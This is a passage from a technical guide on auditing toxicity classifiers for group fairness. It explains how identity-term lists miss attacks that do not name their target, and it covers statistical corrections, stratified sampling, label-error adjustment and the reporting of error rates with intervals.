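They proposed using probabilities instead of firm guesses. Suppose an auditor of attacks on women learns from another source that 5% of the toxic comments without a listed term attack women. Each of those 10,000 comments then counts as one-twentieth of an attack on women, and each matched comment counts as a whole one. The estimated false negative rate is (50 + 0.05 × 2,000) / (500 + 0.05 × 10,000), or 15%. This is closer than the original 10% to the true rate of 30%, but still only half of it. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that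 the classifier passes 20% of the attacks on women that lack a listed term, the same rate as for all toxic comments without one. In the example, it passes 50% of those attacks.

The same problem occurs in lending. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that weighting must understate the gap if Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than comparable white applicants. Chen and colleagues found that, on about 17 million mortgage applications, weighting understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while firm guesses overstated them. How much the guesses overstated the gaps depended on how confident a guess had to be before it was used.

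Weighting would work better with a model that used the whole comment. A toxicity classifier's output depends only on the text, so if the model gave the true probability that a toxic comment with that exact text attacks women, the weighted estimate would be correct on a large sample. This follows from a condition that Chen and colleagues give for their estimator. Accurate probabilities are difficult to get for coded attacks and attacks that don't name the group, because these comments are the hardest for both people and models to assign to a group.

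*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates a group's share of a whole set of cases without trying to classify each case correctly. An auditor could use such a method to estimate the share of attacks on women among the toxic comments a classifier missed and among those it caught. In five kinds of test, the method was more accurate than firm guesses or weighting at measuring differences in how often groups receive a positive decision. The tests did not cover false negative rates.

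Sometimes the data do not justify a single estimate of the gap between groups. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) considered an analyst who has decisions in one dataset and group membership in another. The two datasets share some other information, such as an address. They proved that the analyst cannot determine the true gap, however large the datasets are, unless the shared information perfectly predicts either the group or the outcomes, or the analyst makes further assumptions. Otherwise, the analyst can only calculate the range of gaps that fit the data.

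For the attacks on women, the shared information is whether a comment contains a listed term. The 10,000 comments include 500 attacks on women without a listed term, and the classifier passes 2,000 comments. Those 2,000 could include all 500 attacks or none of them, so the true false negative rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. If the classifier had passed only 300 comments, it could have missed at most 300 of these attacks, and the upper limit would fall to 35%.

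The usefulness of such ranges depends on the quality of the shared information. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues used county and income to stand in for race. Every range they calculated for one race against the others was wide and included zero, so they could not tell which group the lenders favoured. They also used data on 4,891 patients to examine a program that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. These data included genetic markers closely related to both race and the right dose, and the ranges were narrow enough to show that the program was less likely to recommend a high dose correctly for Asian patients than for others.

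Auditors of toxicity classifiers have an advantage over analysts of loan decisions. They can usually run the classifier on comments that people have already labelled by target, so the groups and the decisions are in one dataset. They lose this advantage when a service closes, as Perspective will, and leaves only scores for comments without target labels. The groups and the decisions are then in separate datasets.

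### Whether the list's misses are independent of the classifier's

All these difficulties would shrink if the list missed attacks at random. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, state the condition precisely. Let Y be the true label, A the true group, Ŷ the classifier's decision and Â the guessed group. The decision and the guess must be independent once Y and A are known:

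P(Ŷ, Â | Y, A) = P(Ŷ | Y, A) × P(Â | Y, A)

This means that, among toxic comments that attack women, the classifier is equally likely to catch a comment whether or not the list matched it. In the notation of the match-share formula, f = u.

Awasthi and colleagues proved that under this condition the measured gap in the share of positive cases caught is never larger than the true one. The gap in false negative rates is the same size, so the result covers it too. If the list makes no false matches, their formula simplifies to

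measured gap = true gap / (1 + (1 − m)R)

where R is the number of attacks on the group divided by the number of all other toxic comments. With 1,000 attacks on women, 9,500 other toxic comments and m = 0.5, the auditor would measure 95% of the true gap. A list that missed half the attacks would then do almost no harm. The large errors in the earlier examples all arise because f and u differ.

The condition is doubtful for identity terms because the word that lets the list match a comment may also raise the comment's score. Suppose "gay" adds 0.24, its average effect in the swap tests by Hartmann and colleagues, to an attack that would score 0.55 with "they" in its place. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags the version with "gay", which the list matches, but passes the version with "they", which the list misses.

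The two versions are equally hostile, so the dependence can exist even if unnamed attacks are no subtler than named ones. If unnamed attacks are often subtler, as with "So who's making dinner?", u will be even higher.

Other features of language have the opposite effect. A slur missing from the list may raise a score more than a neutral term would. Hartmann and colleagues also found that terms for Latinx people mostly scored lower than the equivalent terms for White people, so naming that group may make an attack slightly harder to catch. The headline experiment by Jeong and colleagues suggests that hostility can still be detectable when its target is hidden. The evidence makes independence implausible, but it doesn't establish the size of the difference between f and u, or even its direction for every group. An error that varies by group is especially damaging to a fairness audit because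 the audit's purpose is to compare groups.

A more accurate word list does not necessarily make the estimate of bias more accurate. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven models to guess people's gender in a dataset of American incomes, and used each to measure bias in a program that predicts who earns over $50,000. The true gap between men and women was 11.5 points. The models were between 82.7% and 84.5% accurate, but their estimates ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. The least accurate model's estimate was within half a point of the true gap, while the model that gave 20.5 points was more accurate than most others. A matching rule with a higher F1 may likewise give a worse estimate of bias.

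They also proved that, under independence and with two groups of equal size, the best guesser for a given number of errors makes all of them on one group. This would favour a short list of unambiguous terms, which produces few false matches but misses many attacks. Without independence, such a list can be a poor choice, because the attacks it misses may be the ones the classifier fails to flag.

Correcting the estimate is risky for the same reason. Awasthi and colleagues tried a correction on data about 2,883 English and German footballers, guessing nationality from names and predicting wages from age and skill. Independence held well, and with 250 labelled players the correction cut the average error from 8.3 points to 4.6. On the income data, where independence clearly failed, the correction made the estimate less accurate.

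Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) report in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that an uncorrected estimate put the racial gap in predicted reoffending among a set of American criminal defendants at 0.02, when it was really above 0.10. The estimate relied on software that guessed race from names. They proposed a correction that works even when the decisions and the guesses are not independent. It uses the pattern of agreement among three guessers to estimate how often each is wrong. With guessers that were on average 69% accurate, the standard estimates were off by 41% to 60% of the true gap, and the more reliable version of the correction was off by 6% to 32%.

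But the method requires the three guessers to make their mistakes independently. Three word lists would all miss "So who's making dinner?", and the method would count their agreement as evidence that the comment has nothing to do with women. Replacing one list with a language model and another with a human labeller would help only if the model and the labeller tend to miss different attacks, and they may well miss the same ones when they see a comment without its headline.

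A small set of comments with reliable target labels allows a safer check. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) estimate the gap in two ways, both using the probability that each case belongs to the group. One is the weighted estimate described earlier. The other uses a regression to measure how the outcome changes as that probability rises. The true gap lies between the two estimates if a pair of covariances have the same sign, which the labelled cases can show. On voter data, this method gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

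The attacks on women fail this test. Among comments with no listed term, the classifier misses attacks on women more often than other toxic comments, so the first covariance is positive. Among attacks on women, it misses those with a listed term less often than those without one, so the second is negative. The weighted estimate puts women's false negative rate 5 points below everyone else's, and the regression puts it 10.5 points below. The true rate is 11.6 points above, so both estimates have the wrong sign. An auditor with enough labelled comments would at least see that the two covariances have opposite signs and that the range cannot be trusted.

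In *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) show that an imperfect guess at a covariate, such as a comment's topic, can still give a fairly accurate measure of bias without strong independence assumptions. Their main example is toxicity classifiers, but the result does not apply here because they assume that the auditor knows the group. In their setting, an auditor might compare toxic comments aimed at men and at women within the topic of sport, using software to guess which comments are about sport. Prost and colleagues note that errors in the group label itself are a different problem, because the sources of error are then much harder to separate.

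### Results that remain valid

Identity-term audits can still measure wrongful flagging, their main use, because missed attacks are toxic and so cannot enter a false positive rate. In the 18-comment example, the subgroup's false positive rate is 50% and its negative AEG is 0.375 wherever the auditor puts the two missed attacks. Missed attacks don't affect swap tests on harmless sentences either. An auditor measuring wrongful flagging should therefore rely on these measures and treat a low BPSN AUC with caution until someone has checked the low-scoring toxic comments in the background.

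These results cover only harmless comments that contain a listed term, not all harmless comments about the group. Suppose 70% of harmless comments about Muslims contain "Muslim" or a similar term. If the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those and 3% of the rest, its false positive rate for all harmless comments about Muslims is 14.9%, though 20% is still correct for the ones that contain a term.

The false negative rate on matched attacks is also valid for those attacks. An auditor can truthfully report that a classifier passes 10% of toxic comments containing a listed term for women, but it would be a mistake to call this the false negative rate for all attacks on women.

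### Training a classifier to improve its list-based scores

Developers use audit results to choose between classifiers and to retrain them, so measurement errors can make the product worse. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a classifier on comments that attack women, and the list of identity terms matches half of those comments. The first version lets through 10% of the matched comments and 50% of the missed ones. The second lets through 8% and 65%. The second version has the better list-based score, but it lets through 36.5% of all the attacks, compared with 30% for the first.

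Retraining could produce such a change in several ways. The usual remedy for wrongful flagging is to add harmless text containing identity terms to the training data. Harmless passages about Muslims will also contain words such as "mosque" and "headscarf", so a classifier may learn to treat these words as signs of harmless text too, and give a lower score to a demand to shut down the local mosque. Another risk arises when a developer trains directly for equal error rates across list-based groups. An attack without a listed term then counts only as one more toxic comment in a large background, so the classifier can miss more of these attacks with little effect on the measured gap.

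Retraining might also help the classifier catch attacks that don't name a group. If "gay" no longer predicts toxicity, the classifier has to rely on other signs of hostility in its training data, and some of those may also appear in these attacks. The BPSN AUC gives a weak incentive to catch them, since they are among the toxic background comments that should score higher than harmless subgroup comments. But there are easier ways to raise it. In the 18-comment example, cutting the scores of the two highest harmless subgroup comments from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.3 raises the list-based BPSN AUC from 0.71 to 0.92. This benefits the people who wrote those comments, but the two missed attacks still score 0.25 and 0.4, and the classifier still passes them.

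Fabris and colleagues cite two studies of related problems in which standard methods for making a model fairer could make it less fair when the group labels were unreliable. Zhu and colleagues trained a program to recognise smiles in photographs while equalising how often it predicted a smile for men and for women. With unreliable gender labels, the gap between the two rates was 5.8 points and accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 2.1 points and 86.5% with the true labels. Training with their correction gave gaps of 1.5 to 4.5 points, depending on the face-analysis software, and every corrected version was more accurate than the one trained on the uncorrected labels. These results may understate the danger for toxicity classifiers, because the label errors were largely random, whereas a word list consistently misses the same kinds of attack.

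Elzayn and colleagues deal with the problem during training by limiting a probability-based estimate of the gap. They use a small labelled subset to enforce the conditions under which the true gap cannot exceed that estimate. For the same limit on unfairness, their method lost up to 5 percentage points less accuracy than other methods. For a toxicity classifier, the subset would need to include some attacks without identity terms, labelled by the group they target. Otherwise it would miss the same attacks as the list of identity terms.

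The closest evidence from toxicity classifiers comes from Garg and colleagues, who trained a classifier with a penalty for score changes in the swap test. The penalty widened the gap between identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught, which shows that improving one list-based score can worsen the detection of abuse. But all the toxic comments in that comparison contained identity terms, so it does not show what happened to attacks without them. To find out, a developer would have to score the same set of missed attacks before and after retraining, with thresholds set so that the classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless comments each time.

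## Designing an audit that also covers the missed comments

To learn how many attacks an identity-term list misses, an auditor needs people to read some of the comments the list didn't match. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words typical of toxic comments. On Civil Comments, it classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The toxic comments it missed made up 4.1% of those it left in place. An auditor can check an identity-term list in the same way, counting attacks on one group instead of all toxic comments.

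### Deciding what to audit

The auditor should first write down which harm the audit measures and whether the group is the target, subject or author of the comments. An audit of how well a classifier protects Muslims from abuse needs a false negative rate, while an audit of whether people can discuss Islam freely needs a false positive rate. Neither rate measures how the classifier treats comments that Muslims write.

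The list of identity terms is still the right tool for measuring wrongful flagging, so the auditor can keep it for false positive rates and swap tests. To measure protection from abuse, the auditor also has to choose a threshold and define what counts as an attack on the group before anyone labels a comment. Otherwise each labeller will decide separately whether a comment such as "Send them home" counts.

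The audit should use comments collected before any moderation. If the site has already deleted everything its classifier flagged, the only toxic comments left are ones the classifier missed. Wei and colleagues had a related problem when they estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit forums. They had no complete record of the removed comments, so they assumed that every removal was a personal attack. Their results, from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice, are therefore upper limits.

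### Drawing and labelling the sample

The auditor next draws a random sample of the comments that don't match the group's list, including those that match another group's list. A comment that names only Christians may attack Muslims, and an auditor who sampled only comments with no identity term would miss it. To audit several groups, it is easier to draw one random sample from all the site's comments and then sort it by each group's list.

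Labellers should see the headline and the earlier comments in the thread. For each comment, they should record whether it is toxic, which groups it attacks, whether it names them and, if not, what reveals the target. They should not see the classifier's score or any highlighted identity terms, since both could influence their answers. They should label the matched comments the same way, because many toxic comments containing "Muslim" attack people other than Muslims.

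### Estimating the match share

Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments in a month. A list of terms for Muslims matches 4,000 of them, and labellers who read all 4,000 find 600 attacks on Muslims. They then read a random 2,000 of the 96,000 unmatched comments and find 12 attacks, or 0.6%. If the same rate holds for all the unmatched comments, then

missed attacks = 96,000 × 12 / 2,000 = 576

match share = 600 / (600 + 576) = 51%.

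The sample contained only 12 attacks, and another random sample could easily have contained seven or 18. The 95% exact binomial interval for the true rate, which remains reliable for small counts, is 0.31% to 1.05%. That is roughly 300 to 1,000 missed attacks, so the match share is between about 37% and 67%.

The auditor also runs the classifier on the attacks that labellers found. Suppose it passes 60 of the 600 matched attacks and six of the 12 missed by the list:

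| Attacks on Muslims | Labelled | Passed by the classifier | False negative rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by the list | 600 | 60 | 10% | 8% to 13% |
| Missed by the list | 12 | 6 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| All attacks (estimate) | – | – | 30% | About 15% to 45% |

The last row combines the first two with the match-share formula. The intervals in the first two rows don't overlap, which is good evidence that the classifier does worse on the attacks the list missed. But 12 comments are too few to estimate how much worse, and the interval for all attacks is too wide for most comparisons with another group.

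More labels would help, but a simple random sample has to be large to estimate how often rare comments occur. Wei and colleagues calculated that labellers must read about 96(1 − p)/p comments to estimate a rate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. That is 9,508 comments for a rate of 1%, 95,941 for 0.1%, and about 15,900 for the 0.6% in the example. At 40 seconds a comment, one person would need about 22 hours to read 2,000 comments and 177 hours to read 15,900.

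### Sampling likely attacks more heavily

A model can reduce this work by picking out comments that are more likely to be attacks. Suppose it scores the 96,000 unmatched comments and the auditor separates the 6,000 highest-scoring comments from the other 90,000. Labellers still read 2,000 comments, but 500 now come from the high-scoring set and 1,500 from the rest.

| Set | Comments | Labelled | Attacks found | Comments each one represents | Estimated attacks |
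|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 6,000 | 500 | 38 | 12 | 456 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 1,500 | 2 | 60 | 120 |

The estimates are again 576 missed attacks and a match share of 51%, but the 95% interval narrows to roughly 39% to 59%. The auditor can also test the classifier on 40 missed attacks instead of 12.

Without the weights, 40 attacks in 2,000 comments would be a rate of 2%, which would wrongly imply 1,920 missed attacks and a match share of only 24%. The false negative rate needs the same correction. If the classifier passes 15 of the 38 high-scoring attacks and both of the others, the unweighted rate is 17/40, or 43%. The weighted rate is (15 × 12 + 2 × 60) / 576, or 52%.

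Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two attacks with low scores, since each represents 60 comments. The low-scoring set is worth sampling even though labellers find so little there, because it contains the attacks that the model fails to recognise. Skipping it would leave out those attacks, much as the list leaves out others.

For the same reason, the auditor should avoid using the classifier under audit to choose comments. The attacks it misses have low scores, so labellers would see few of them and each would carry a large weight. The weighted estimate would still be correct on average, but its confidence interval could be very wide. A separately trained model that reads both the headline and the comment would probably be more useful.

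Wei and colleagues recommend dividing comments into equal-sized sets by score, labelling a few from each, and using the results to decide where to label more. On Civil Comments, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. On the Reddit forums, the estimated saving was 15% to 42%, but the published intervals look too narrow. They report the rate of personal attacks in r/politics to within about 8% of its value from 400 labelled comments, while their own formula requires over 1,000 comments to get within 20%.

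The auditor can also give each comment its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does this daily at Pinterest. Leaving aside how often people viewed each item, the chance p of drawing an item with risk score s is proportional to

s^γ + ε.

The exponent γ sets how strongly sampling favours items with high scores, and the small constant ε gives every item some chance of being selected. Each violation found is then weighted by 1/p, where p is the item's probability of selection, so items that were less likely to be selected count for more. Over a year, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

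Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few low-scoring violations had enormous weights. When they made the risk score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. An auditor with a poor model therefore needs more labels for the same precision, but the result stays unbiased as long as the auditor applies the weights.

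Pinterest weights each item by its views because it measures how often people see violations rather than how often people post them. An auditor could weight comments the same way, so that an attack that 10,000 people read counts for more than one that nobody saw. The match share would then describe the abuse readers encounter.

### Correcting for wrong labels

All these estimates assume that the labels are right. False positives are the greater danger when attacks are rare, because there are so many other comments to mislabel. Suppose a labeller, human or machine, recognises a share r of attacks and wrongly marks a share f of other comments as attacks. If the true rate of attacks is θ, the labeller will report a rate of

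q = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, first developed for medical screening tests:

θ = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the example, θ is 0.6%. A labeller with r = 90% and f = 0.5% would mark 1.04% of the unmatched comments as attacks. The auditor would then estimate about 1,000 missed attacks instead of 576, and a match share of 38% instead of 51%. The formula corrects this if the auditor knows r and f exactly, but an auditor who put f at 0.4% would still estimate about 680 missed attacks. The interval for the match share should therefore account for uncertainty in r and f as well as sampling error.

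An auditor who uses language-model labels can remove most of the false positives by having people check each comment the model marks as an attack. The labeller above would mark about 1,000 of the 96,000 unmatched comments, which one person could read in 11 hours. About 520 of those would be real attacks, far more than in a random sample of the same size. People would still need to read a random sample of the unmarked comments to estimate how many attacks the model missed.

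Pinterest checks its language-model labels in a similar way. Specialists first label a test set, and a new measurement starts only if the model's results on that set are close enough to human results. People then relabel a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report an F1 within about 0.5% of human reviewers' and costs over 90% lower. Those results cover Pinterest's policies on images, video and text, so they don't show how well the same models would recognise attacks that don't name the group.

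A single correction for all groups isn't enough if the labeller makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) used Perspective to label 448,000 Civil Comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic somewhat more often when human labellers had connected them with race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the analysis used Perspective's labels, but that relationship disappeared when it used human labels.

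TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four ways of correcting such errors with a small set of human labels. In their simulations, only maximum likelihood adjustment worked both for random errors and for errors linked to other variables, whichever variable the classifier had measured. This method estimates the pattern of errors together with the relationship being studied. Only one of the 48 published studies they reviewed had made any correction. For an audit, this means having people check enough labels for each group, and check matched and unmatched comments separately.

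### What other methods can add

The random sample shows how common the missed attacks are, but it contains few of them and may not show why the classifier fails. Other methods can help, but each misses different things.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Which kinds of wording a classifier gets wrong | How common each kind is, and attacks that depend on context |
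| Raters from the targeted group | Comments that other raters misjudge | Comments that never reach the raters |
| Language-model labels checked by people | Rare attacks among more comments than people could read | Attacks that the model doesn't recognise |
| Finding words shared by false positives | Triggers that nobody thought to list | Attacks that the classifier passes |
| Outlier detection | Errors on unusual comments | Attacks in ordinary wording |

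A functional test checks one ability of a classifier, using short examples whose correct labels are clear. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests in English, with 3,728 examples. The tests are based on earlier research and on interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, such as "I hate immigrants", and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants". Five people checked each example, and the researchers removed those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

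Perspective caught 98.6% of the explicit expressions of hatred and 85% of the implicit insults, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo. But it correctly passed only 15.6% of comments that quoted hate speech to condemn it. An overall error rate would not have shown which kind of comment Perspective misclassified most. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the same weakness in three older language models, which wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of the comments that quoted hate to condemn it.

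HateCheck provides little evidence about how classifiers handle attacks that don't name a group. Röttger and colleagues left out anything that readers need context to understand, and they filled most of their templates with a group's name or a slur. Even the examples that test pronouns name the group. An auditor also can't treat every HateCheck label as a toxicity label. For example, "You make me sick" counts as non-hateful because it attacks an individual, but it may well be toxic.

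HateCheck uses the same templates for seven groups, so researchers can compare the effect of each group's name. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) did this with 333 templates in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*. The classifiers they tested gave the same sentence higher scores when it named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it named women or disabled people. They then tested Perspective's identity-attack score on more varied examples written by GPT-3.5. It caught 97% of the hateful examples about Black people, but only 62% of those about women and 55% of those about disabled people. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 98%, 83% and 93% respectively. Most of these attacks name their target, yet the detection rates still differ so much between groups that an auditor can't apply one group's error rate to another.

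Similar tests exist in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, but it omits reclaimed slurs because most have no direct equivalent across languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. Models that weren't fine-tuned on its data often had an F1 below 0.5 on implicit insults, while fine-tuned models usually scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Even the fine-tuned models struggled when the attack and the group's name were in different clauses or sentences.

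To test attacks that don't name their target, an auditor could write pairs of comments such as "Send the refugees home" and "Send them home" and place both under the same headline about refugees. Both comments are equally hostile, so a difference in the classifier's error rates between the two versions would show the effect of naming the group. The auditor must give the classifier the same input it normally receives, whether that is the comment alone or the comment with the headline.

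**Raters from the targeted group.** People who belong to a group may recognise insults that others overlook. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, one commenter complained that a news story hadn't mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white, adding "Jus' sayin'". Every African American rater who saw the comment called it toxic, but no one in the control pool did. Perspective scored it at 0.38, which is below a typical threshold, so an audit that used only the control pool's labels would count it as correctly classified.

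Overall, African American raters were about as likely as the control pool to call a comment toxic, and LGBTQ raters were only slightly more likely. Where the African American and control pools disagreed strongly, the control pool judged more of the comments toxic (7.2% compared with 4.5%). The choice of raters also affected how well the classifiers performed when Goyal and colleagues trained one on each pool's labels and tested all three on HateCheck. The AUC was 0.79 for the classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels, 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's.

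Goyal and colleagues chose many of the comments because they mentioned Black or LGBTQ people, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters inside or outside a group are better at recognising attacks that don't name it. An auditor could find out by giving both pools of raters the same unmatched comments, then reporting a match share and error rates for each pool. This work exposes people to abuse of their own group. To limit the harm, Goyal and colleagues kept comments with a Perspective score above 0.6 to 30% of the total and gave raters a chatroom for support.

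### Audits without group labels

Some auditors look for patterns in a classifier's errors without first deciding which groups to compare. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited a model that kept mildly abusive tweets out of Twitter's recommendations. They trained a second, simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether the first had wrongly flagged it. They then read the 350 words, out of a vocabulary of 6,313, that best predicted a false positive.

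The words included familiar identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim", reclaimed slurs, country names, and words such as "racist" that people use when they object to abuse. Few auditors would have listed all of these. Yee and colleagues then calculated subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC for the words most relevant to marginalised groups. Retraining the model with about 46,000 more tweets containing those words reduced the gap in BPSN AUC between the best and worst words from 0.32 to 0.26. Results improved for some words and got worse for others, and the researchers could not find out why.

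The method is a good way to extend a list used to test for wrongful flagging, but it wasn't designed to find missed attacks. An auditor could adapt it to look for words that predict false negatives, which might turn up slurs and coded terms that the list lacks. It would probably not work for comments like "Not on my street" or "So who's making dinner?", which share no distinctive word. Yee and colleagues note that their method finds the most widespread problems and may overlook those of small communities.

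*Centering the Margins* (Raman, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) focused on small communities. The researchers used software to find the 5% of comments that differed most from their neighbours in a sample of 20,589 Civil Comments. In one version, they counted a comment as an outlier if its combination of identity labels was unusual. These outliers mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest. The mean squared error of Perspective's scores was higher on them, by 70.4% for identity attack and 35.6% for general toxicity.

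That version finds combinations of groups that an auditor might not think to compare, but it still depends on people labelling the groups. Another version looks for unusual text and needs no group labels. Its outliers had a mean squared error 37.2% higher for identity attacks but only 5% higher for general toxicity. This measure combines scores that are too high with scores that are too low, so it doesn't show whether the model was flagging harmless comments or passing attacks. Someone has to read the outliers to find that out, and to see which groups they concern. An auditor could include unusual comments as a separate set in the sample, with its own weight.

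An audit that compares groups of authors can violate their privacy if it guesses each person's race or religion. Fabris and colleagues tested methods for estimating a group's share of a population and found that two of them estimated disparities accurately but were poor at identifying individual members. An auditor can therefore estimate a gap between groups of authors without reliable guesses about each person.

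### Reporting the result

A common mistake is to call a classifier "fair to Muslims" on the strength of comments that contain "Muslim". Anyone judging an audit can look for several other signs that it claims too much:

- It gives one false negative rate for a group but no estimate of the match share.
- It checks the list on comments that researchers collected with a similar list.
- It describes results for comments about a group as results for the group's members or for "users".
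- It ranks groups without intervals, or when the intervals are too wide to support a ranking.
- It relies on target labels from a language model that nobody has checked for each group.
- It says that the list misses nothing because a small sample contained no missed attacks. If labellers had found none in 2,000 of the 96,000 unmatched comments, there could still be over 140 among the rest.

The IBM practitioners who chose a classifier for how well it caught abuse of minority groups had seen no such warning about comments without a listed term. A short statement of scope can supply it. For the example in this section, it might read:

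> At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier failed to flag 10% of toxic comments that attacked Muslims and contained a term on our list (95% interval 8% to 13%). We estimate that 51% of all toxic comments attacking Muslims on this site in March contained a listed term (37% to 67%). We found 12 attacks without a listed term, and the classifier failed to flag six of them (21% to 79%). We did not test how it treats comments written by Muslims.
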